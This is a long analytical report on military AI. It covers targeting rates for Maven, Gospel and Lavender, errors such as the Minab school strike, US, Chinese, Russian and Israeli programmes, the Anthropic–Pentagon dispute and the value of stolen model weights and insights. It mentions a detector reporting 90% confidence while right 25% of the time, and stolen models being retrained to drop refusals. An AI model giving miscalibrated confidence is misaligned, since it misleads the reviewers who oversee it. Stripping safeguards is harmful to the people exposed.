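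Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Two different figures of 1,000

Articles about Maven often mention 1,000 targets an hour and 1,000 targets in a day. Neither figure is a measured rate at which the software recommends targets.

The earliest traceable source for the hourly figure is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises. The corps needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* also described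 the number as a goal. That year, a general in the corps gave Maven a "C" grade and said officials would welcome anything better, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

Later accounts describe the goal as an existing capability. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* states that the system can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says that Cooper "seemingly confirmed" the goal when he said that AI had cut processes from hours to seconds, but his statement did not include a number of targets per hour.

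The daily figure has better support. The Washington Post reported in early March that US forces had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February. CSIS and the Los Angeles Times put the total above 1,000. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), the Post's sources said the system had produced hundreds of possible targets during the preparations, with coordinates and a ranking.

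This figure counts strikes, so it depends on the number of aircraft and missiles ready as well as on software. Planners also had time to prepare the target list before the war. CSIS calls the pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but no public data separates the software's contribution from these other factors. After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

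| Figure | What it counts | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour without Maven, 80 with it | One officer's estimate of his own targeting decisions | 30 and 80 |
| 5,000 a day | Reported processing rate with language models | 208 |
| 1,000 an hour | Army goal for decisions, including rejections | 1,000 |
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran | 42 |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | 14 |

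The first two rows come from Manson's reporting. Even 5,000 targets a day is only a fifth of the Army's goal, but it is about 15 times the average number US forces struck each day in Iran. At that pace, worthwhile targets and the time to check them would run short long before the software reached its limit.

### What language models add

Computer vision finds objects in pictures, but much intelligence is text, such as agents' reports, captured documents and transcripts of intercepted calls. A language model can translate and summarise a transcript. It can also help analysts search a large archive. When an analyst asks which units have moved through a certain port, search software retrieves the relevant reports and the model writes an answer from them.

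Anthropic's Claude did this work in Maven from late 2024. Users can upload documents for analysis and build simple AI assistants without writing code. According to CSIS, Maven's former chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that the models could take in thousands of computer vision detections and identify patterns over time. The system can also draft possible plans of attack. Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, which is normally a slow legal process.

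The military's AI use peaked during the war at about 20 billion tokens a day, an increase of 4,425%, or about 45 times the earlier level, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 15 billion words a day, most of which no person can have read.

An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No comparable public figure exists for accuracy, and summaries can introduce new errors. For example, a summary that shortens a report's description of a building from "probably a naval barracks in 2016" to "a naval barracks" omits the uncertainty and the date.

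The military does not seem to depend on one developer's model. Just before the war, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Palantir's chief technology officer has since said that Maven can run models from xAI and OpenAI as well as open-weight ones. CSET studied two further uses, ammunition resupply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties, and found that the main obstacle was access to data. Much of the data sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, a problem that a better model would not solve.

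### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli air force ran out of targets in its 2014 war in Gaza, and in 2019 the military set up a directorate to find more. The directorate uses a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that resemble known enemy sites. An analyst decides whether to send each recommendation on. The inputs and the scoring method are secret.

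Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the Gospel system produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, half of which Israel attacked, compared with 50 a year previously. That would be 730 times faster. An academic interviewed by the American broadcaster NPR estimated that 20 officers might find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel might find 200 in 10 to 12 days, which would be 50 to 120 times faster. Both estimates measure the number of targets produced, not the share that were correct.

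Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to six Israeli intelligence officers. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported their accounts in April 2024 in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, and The Guardian also published them. By their account, the software was trained on data about known members and looked for people with similar traits, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. At one point, its list of suspected members contained 37,000 men.

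The officers said that the military approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample and finding it 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men on it were listed wrongly. Accuracy is also lower toward the bottom of the list, so lowering the threshold to get more targets adds the least reliable names. For example, if the 20,000 highest-scoring names were 95% correct and the full list was 90% correct, only 84% of the remaining 17,000 names would be correct.

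One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. Officers also said that the military often bombed low-ranking suspects at home, using unguided bombs that destroyed the whole building. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked suspects and signalled when they returned to their families. One officer defended using Lavender for junior militants, saying that there is no time in wartime to investigate each of them.

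The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that every target meets the definitions in international law. The two sides agree that software helped compile the information and that people approved the targets, but they disagree about whether the software scored people and how carefully anyone checked the targets. The accounts of six separate witnesses are substantial evidence, but the witnesses are anonymous, and neither side has published the records that would settle the dispute.

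Israel has also moved some of this analysis onto aircraft. In 2026 Haaretz reported on internal documents about Server in the Sky, software on Hermes drones that classifies targets and determines which units should receive the information. A related system uses ten cameras to watch up to 80 square kilometres from one aircraft.

### Chinese and Russian systems

The evidence for Chinese systems consists mostly of research papers. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence and decision support. They trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small dataset for a language model. In 2025 Reuters reported a claim from Xi'an Technological University that a system based on the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios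 in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. These papers are evidence of interest and of what the researchers could build with open models, but they don't show that Chinese commanders have anything like Maven.

Russian units use Strelets, a portable system that passes target coordinates from scouts and drones to artillery. It shortens the delay before firing, but there is little public evidence that a trained model selects or ranks the targets.

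### Where errors enter

On the first day of the Iran campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

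The error therefore occurred before any neural network scanned an image. Maven's database entry listed the school as a military facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. A better object detector or more sensors would not have helped unless someone had set the software to compare the database entry with recent pictures.

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials had told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. According to the later account, people also relied too heavily on the software, which is also a human error.

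Some errors in training data are harder to see. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel's developers had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the cases they rejected. Without those cases, the software has few examples of innocent buildings that look suspicious. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers. Software trained on them would tend to give high scores to other civilians with similar habits.

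A network can also fail when conditions change. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm in Maven got worse as the weather shifted, and asked its developers to improve it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the corps's analysts recognised a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but there are no newer public figures to compare.

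The software's confidence may not fall along with its accuracy. In 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force program that looked for missiles. Its developers had trained it on images taken at a slant. When it received images taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A reviewer who used the confidence score to choose which detections to check would have skipped most of the mistakes.

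Reviewers can also approve by habit. If 99 recommendations out of 100 are sound, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time and may never hear about the exception. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House warned that approval could become "a mere formality", according to Klare. Airport security services deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans their staff check. A military could likewise insert known bad targets into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers approved. No results of such a test are public for Maven or Lavender.

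### Speed, civilian harm and accountability

Supporters argue that fast targeting lets US forces disable an enemy's defences before it can respond or rebuild. Stanley told a technology conference that humans and machines each make mistakes on their own, but that the right combination could drastically reduce errors, according to Breaking Defense. He also said he worried more about keeping up with the demand for computing power than about the adversary.

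A faster system causes more wrongful strikes unless its error rate falls. If one target in 500 rests on a mistake like the one at Minab, a campaign of 1,300 targets includes about three such strikes, and a campaign of 13,000 includes 26. To keep the number at three, the error rate would have to fall tenfold. There is no public evidence on whether the error rate fell in the Iran campaign. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

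Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no sign that Maven's algorithms reduced civilian harm in Somalia after US forces introduced them there in December 2017. The investigation, for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that harm increased. The comparison cannot isolate the software's effect, because the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year. More direct evidence comes from the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

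Careful review was possible despite the pace of the Iran campaign. Checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours. Centcom's civilian-harm team used to have ten people, who could have done that in five ten-hour days. By the time of the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had left one person, who would have needed 50 such days. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site, and the Los Angeles Times reports that commanders had also chosen to leave those teams out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

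After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some, according to a person familiar with the work. Software can therefore help protect civilians if the customer asks for it. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

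Accountability for Minab remains unsettled. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. By September the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months, but it was still unreleased in late November. A decision-support system makes responsibility harder to assign because many people can contribute to the same mistake. At Minab these included the staff who maintained the database, the analyst whose note had no effect, the planners who trusted the software and the commander who approved the list.

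It is also unclear whether faster targeting has brought much strategic benefit. Maven can rank 13,000 targets by importance, but it does not determine whether destroying them will end the war. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

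## How the United States, China, Russia and Israel organise military AI

The United States, China, Russia and Israel all get much of their military AI from outside their armed forces. The United States relies on Palantir and the developers of language models. The four governments differ in how firmly they control their suppliers and in what they cannot buy. The evidence about them also comes from different sources. The United States publishes orders, budgets and court rulings, while China publishes its goals and some procurement notices. Outsiders get much of what they know about Russian systems from Ukrainians who take apart captured weapons, and much of what they know about Israeli systems from journalists.

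### American strategy and money

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In the strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he called military AI a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the chance that a model does something its makers and users did not intend.

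Hegseth set up seven projects, each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for uses ranging from campaign planning to strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence, though the published description is too vague to show what it will build. The other two give commercial models and agents to the department's three million staff. One of these, the GenAI.mil platform, had more than 1.7 million users nine months after its launch, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, though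 that total includes anyone who opened it once.

Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The 30-day rule leaves American troops about a month behind the public. A spy who copied a model before its release could therefore get it to a foreign army before American troops had it, unless the developer had given the Pentagon early access.

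The largest request for military AI in the 2027 budget was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and other systems with American commandos. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that only $1 billion of this was ordinary annual funding. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

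Congress has so far backed little more than the ordinary part of the request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each supported $1 billion in their versions of the annual defence policy bill. The Senate committee would also restrict the group's funds until the Pentagon delivers reports that Congress required in earlier years. House appropriators, who write the spending bills, also approved $1 billion and called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The summary of the Senate Republicans' bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the group. If that is on top of the original $1 billion, the group would get about 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7% of what the Pentagon wanted.

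Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged on 5 December that the reconciliation bill would probably not pass. He said the administration would look for "different vehicles". Congress had not yet passed a final defence spending bill, and the government faced a possible shutdown on 11 December. The $54.6 billion is therefore a poor forecast of spending on autonomous weapons, though it is good evidence of how much the administration values them.

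The same problem affects the "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", for which the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion, all of it through reconciliation. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the same request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The two totals probably cover different items.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The command would gather the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). American combatant commands normally fight with equipment that the Army, Navy and Air Force buy for them. A command with powers like those of a service could buy its own drones and shape its personnel's careers and training. Hegseth argued that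 Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, in which soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs revise equipment together.

A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders are Owen West, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who developed uncrewed systems. Their memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operation and 7 January as the deadline for sending President Trump a candidate for commander. It also gives the team until the end of December to discuss the new powers with Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

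A new combatant command needs legislation, and support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. That might produce a headquarters on time, but with less authority over money and personnel than Hegseth described.

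### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon buys its frontier models from private companies. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* names eight companies that will put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not on the list, although it was the first frontier developer to put its models on those networks.

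Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's contracts had never covered either use. He objected that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that such surveillance might be lawful only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

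His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's frontier models are too unreliable to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and said it had not accepted. The American directive on autonomous weapons allows their use, subject to review, so a contract for "any lawful use" could cover them.

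Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that the military makes military decisions, but disagreed about whether a supplier may exclude a lawful use. The Pentagon's position has a practical advantage, since a commander cannot rely on a tool whose maker might object to the plan. Anthropic argued that a company knows best where its own product fails, and claimed that its two exceptions had never held up the military's use of Claude.

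According to Amodei, officials threatened to drop Anthropic, to declare it a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Hegseth announced the risk designation and issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March. The designation allows the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

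Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September. The vote was two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic could influence the model because it had trained the model and could in theory update it. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later fixed these. The first argument would apply to every AI company, since they all train their models and can update them.

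Seventeen former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. They called the government's reasoning a pretext, because Hegseth had announced his decision before finishing the legally required review. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also warned of harm to the military, which was still interested in Claude Mythos for its cyber abilities. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

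Meanwhile the Pentagon moved its work to other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected in September to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. If they kept to that schedule, replacing Anthropic took about seven months. A spy could therefore probably learn much the same from any of several companies.

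Hegseth listed computing power, model innovation, capital markets and two decades of combat data among America's advantages. The data is probably the weakest of these, because the military struggles to use what it has, as CSET found in its study of Maven. His strategy orders every part of the department to hand over catalogues of its data, which a 2021 memorandum had already required, and gives officials seven days to justify refusing a request for data. Most of the combat data also comes from wars against lightly armed opponents, so it would help little in recognising a Chinese submarine.

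### China: commercial suppliers and open models

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three parts. Mechanisation supplied vehicles and aircraft, informatisation connected them through networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI throughout the force. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities. These official texts are reliable evidence of what the leadership wants, but not of what any unit can do.

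Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare, and created a separate Information Support Force to run the military's networks. Since 2017 Xi has also chaired a commission on military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and laboratories into defence work.

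China announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan ($250 billion) for 2025 but did not disclose how much was for AI. CSET researchers estimated from 343 public contracts that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI in 2020. The sample left out secret contracts, so the true figure was probably higher, and the data are now six years old.

A later CSET study examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were non-traditional suppliers that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, or about three each. This is the best evidence that military-civil fusion reaches well beyond the state arms makers. The study does not show whether the products worked, or how large the contracts were compared with secret ones.

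The Chinese military can get language models without a contract by downloading openly released ones. The researchers who built ChatBIT started from Meta's Llama. Its licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce that once someone had downloaded the model. Chinese buyers have since turned to Chinese models. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. An unnamed American official also told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. A mention in a tender shows demand, but it may not have led to a working system.

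An open-weight model suits an army because its engineers can train it further on secret documents and the developer cannot cut off their access. A Chinese unit can download DeepSeek without negotiating conditions, whereas the Pentagon spent 2026 fighting in court over a supplier's conditions. A Chinese company would also find it hard to refuse a direct request, because the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support intelligence work.

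China's most serious shortage is of advanced chips, whose sale to China the United States has restricted since October 2022, under rules that have changed several times. The restrictions matter much more for training models than for using them. The American military's wartime peak of 20 billion tokens a day is about 231,000 a second, which about 2,300 advanced chips could handle if each processed 100 tokens a second (an assumed rate). China could set aside that many for its armed forces, and Reuters found in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips. Developing a new frontier model takes far more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The restrictions therefore limit China's military mainly by slowing the companies whose models it uses.

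China also lacks recent combat data. Its last major war was against Vietnam in 1979, so its engineers have to train and test AI systems on exercises, simulations and footage from other countries' wars.

### Russia: fast adaptation on foreign chips

In 2017 President Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia's national AI strategy, which he signed in 2019 and revised in 2024, deals mostly with the civilian economy. The armed forces have developed their use of AI largely through combat, so the way they organise it took shape after the invasion of Ukraine. The defence ministry created an AI department in 2022. In 2024 it set up Rubikon, a centre whose drone crews fight at the front, train other units and pass on what works. By November 2025 Russia had also formed a separate branch of the armed forces for uncrewed systems.

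Small workshops and volunteers supplied many of the early drones, and the defence ministry later adopted and scaled up the designs that worked. This system gives Russian engineers daily results against an enemy who is also adapting, which American and Chinese engineers have to simulate. Russia budgeted about 13.5 trillion roubles ($145 billion) for national defence in 2025 but published no figure for military AI.

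Russian weapons depend on foreign electronics. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U drone ran its software on an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, attached to a small computer from a Chinese company. In 2022, RUSI researchers examined 27 Russian weapons and pieces of equipment and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia evades sanctions, but other people can inspect the parts, so this evidence is stronger than most claims by one side in a war.

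A Jetson module is smaller than a bank card and is also used in factory robots and cameras, so a trader can easily ship it through a third country. Russia can therefore keep equipping its drones, though at higher prices and with some risk of interruption. Data-centre chips are harder to smuggle in bulk. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, and the companies that train Russian language models, mainly Sberbank and Yandex, have far less computing power than their American and Chinese competitors. At the start of 2025, Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

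Russia is also short of engineers. Its digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the sector's workforce, had left the country in 2022. But the shortage of chips probably limits Russia more. It could run a stolen small model on the boards it already imports, but it would struggle to run a stolen frontier model for a whole army.

### Israel: intelligence units and American clouds

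Israel's military AI grew out of its intelligence corps, especially Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, and Unit 9900, which analyses images. The army selects gifted 18-year-olds, trains them in these units and releases them after a few years. Many then start or join technology companies and return as reservists. The New York Times described a centre called The Studio, where soldiers worked with reservists from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta on new tools for the war in Gaza. Ideas can therefore pass from a company to an army unit without a procurement contract.

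Israel has published no AI strategy comparable to Hegseth's. The closest it has to a statement of doctrine is *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by a brigadier general writing as "Y.S." The Guardian later identified him as Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200. He argued that machines should help officers find targets faster than any human team could. The most important official step came in January 2025, when the defence ministry announced an AI and Autonomy Administration to direct research and purchases. The ministry does not publish an AI budget. Israel receives $3.8 billion a year in American military aid under an agreement that runs until 2028.

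Israel has skilled people and unusual data but relies on American companies for computing power. In 2021 the government signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The Associated Press reported, based on internal company data, that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had grown to nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. That figure measures activity, not how many targets the software influenced.

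Israel's reliance on American cloud companies became a problem in 2025. After The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company reviewed its contracts and in September cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry. By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings. Microsoft enforced its limits on a government customer, whereas the US government punished a supplier for setting them. The Guardian later reported that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if they think Israel has broken their terms of use. The clause protects Israel better than Microsoft's contract did, but an American export ban could probably override it.

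Unit 8200 has tried to close part of the gap itself. According to The Guardian, it began training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations because commercial models handled written Arabic better than spoken dialects. Israel's advantage lies in recordings like these, which no AI company has. A frontier model would require far more chips and money than Israel, with about ten million people, is likely to devote to one.

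### Strengths and shortages compared

The last two columns of the table are inferences from the evidence above, because governments do not publish which secrets they want.

| State | Basis of the evidence | Has | Lacks most | Would gain most from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly official: orders, budget tables, court rulings | Chips, frontier developers, capital | Usable military data | Others' recent combat data; Chinese methods for running models cheaply |
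| China | Official goals; outside analysis of procurement | Many commercial suppliers, strong open-weight models | Advanced chips, then combat data | American training methods and model weights |
| Russia | Official decrees; Ukrainian reports and captured parts | Daily combat experience, quick feedback from the front | Chips, then engineers | Small trained models that run on cheap boards |
| Israel | A few official announcements; mostly journalists' sources | Intelligence data, skilled reservists | Its own large-scale computing | Frontier weights that it could run without a foreign cloud |

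## Which AI secrets would improve military systems

A spy service that stole a frontier model could use it to break into more networks than its own hackers have time for. The model would do little to help a navy distinguish submarines from trawlers if the navy lacks recordings of submarines. The gain also depends on a state's absorptive capacity, meaning the chips, data, engineers and organisation it needs to turn a secret into a working system.

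### Model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. Sella Nevo of RAND told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train, while running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At that price, the American military's wartime peak of 20 billion tokens a day would cost at most $100,000 a day. Training GPT-4 cost as much as running a model at that peak for more than two years.

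A state that runs a stolen copy on its own chips also escapes the developer's monitoring, and its engineers can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They may still have to work out details of the network's design and write software to run it, but Nevo considers this a small task compared with training a model.

Stolen weights lose value quickly, because a state can wait for a similar model anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A spy service that took three months to steal a model and set it up would be only one month ahead of a state that had waited. The lead would be longer if the service stole a model the developer had not released or had restricted to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

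Even a short lead can matter in cyber operations, because a service that used a four-month lead to plant hidden access in foreign networks might keep that access for years. Nevo adds that a model capable of serious harm does not become safer when a better one appears.

A state cannot always make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Extra copies add work only on tasks the model can already do. The paper is about AI research, but the distinction also applies to hacking. If an open-weight model cannot get past a network's last defence, running a thousand copies of it probably won't help.

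### What makes an insight worth stealing

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an algorithmic insight is sometimes worth more to a thief than any single model, even though the thief cannot run it, because it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned this technique before it was published could have made all its later models much more useful. A thief unable to train models could still sell the insight to a state that can.

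The RAND study lists four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks, including size. Some insights fit into a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code. At 100 megabits a second, copying the ten terabytes of data that GPT-4 reportedly trained on would take nine days, and copying a 350-gigabyte weight file, the size of GPT-3's, would take eight hours. A page of notes would take less than a thousandth of a second, and an employee could memorise it instead.

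Another property is access, the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Nevo gives an example about weights that applies equally here. If 50 employees can read a secret, and each independently has a 98% chance of not leaking it, the chance that none of them leaks it is only about 36%.

A secret's medium determines which methods of spying work. Hackers can copy code from a server, but a recruiter or a hidden microphone may be the only way to get an idea that researchers have discussed and never written down. Observability is how much outsiders can infer about the insight from the product. Several other developers produced reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A training trick that leaves no trace in the product is harder to copy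 without spying.

The value of the insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. A transferable insight works on other models, chips and tasks. A method for teaching models to use software tools could carry over from office work to hacking, but it would not help a sonar classifier. Shelf life is the time until a better technique replaces the insight or a rival discovers it independently. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, so stealing the design on the release day would have saved that team at most seven months.

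RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and the difficulty of protecting it. The central idea of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Its inventors published it in 2017, so nobody needed to spy to get it. The value of spying to obtain insights today depends on what companies have discovered since then and not published, which outsiders cannot measure.

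Stolen insights also save experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances have needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed attempts. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, but the hardware served many purposes, so the difference is not the price of the research. A thief who knew which experiments had failed could skip them.

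### How much compute an insight can replace

RAND measures the value of insights using a figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

Suppose a rival has a fifth of the leader's compute and knows all the same techniques. It cannot yet train a model as good as the leader's newest one. After t months of further progress in algorithms, the same result takes only 2^(−t/8) of the original compute. That fraction falls to one-fifth when

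t = 8 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 months.

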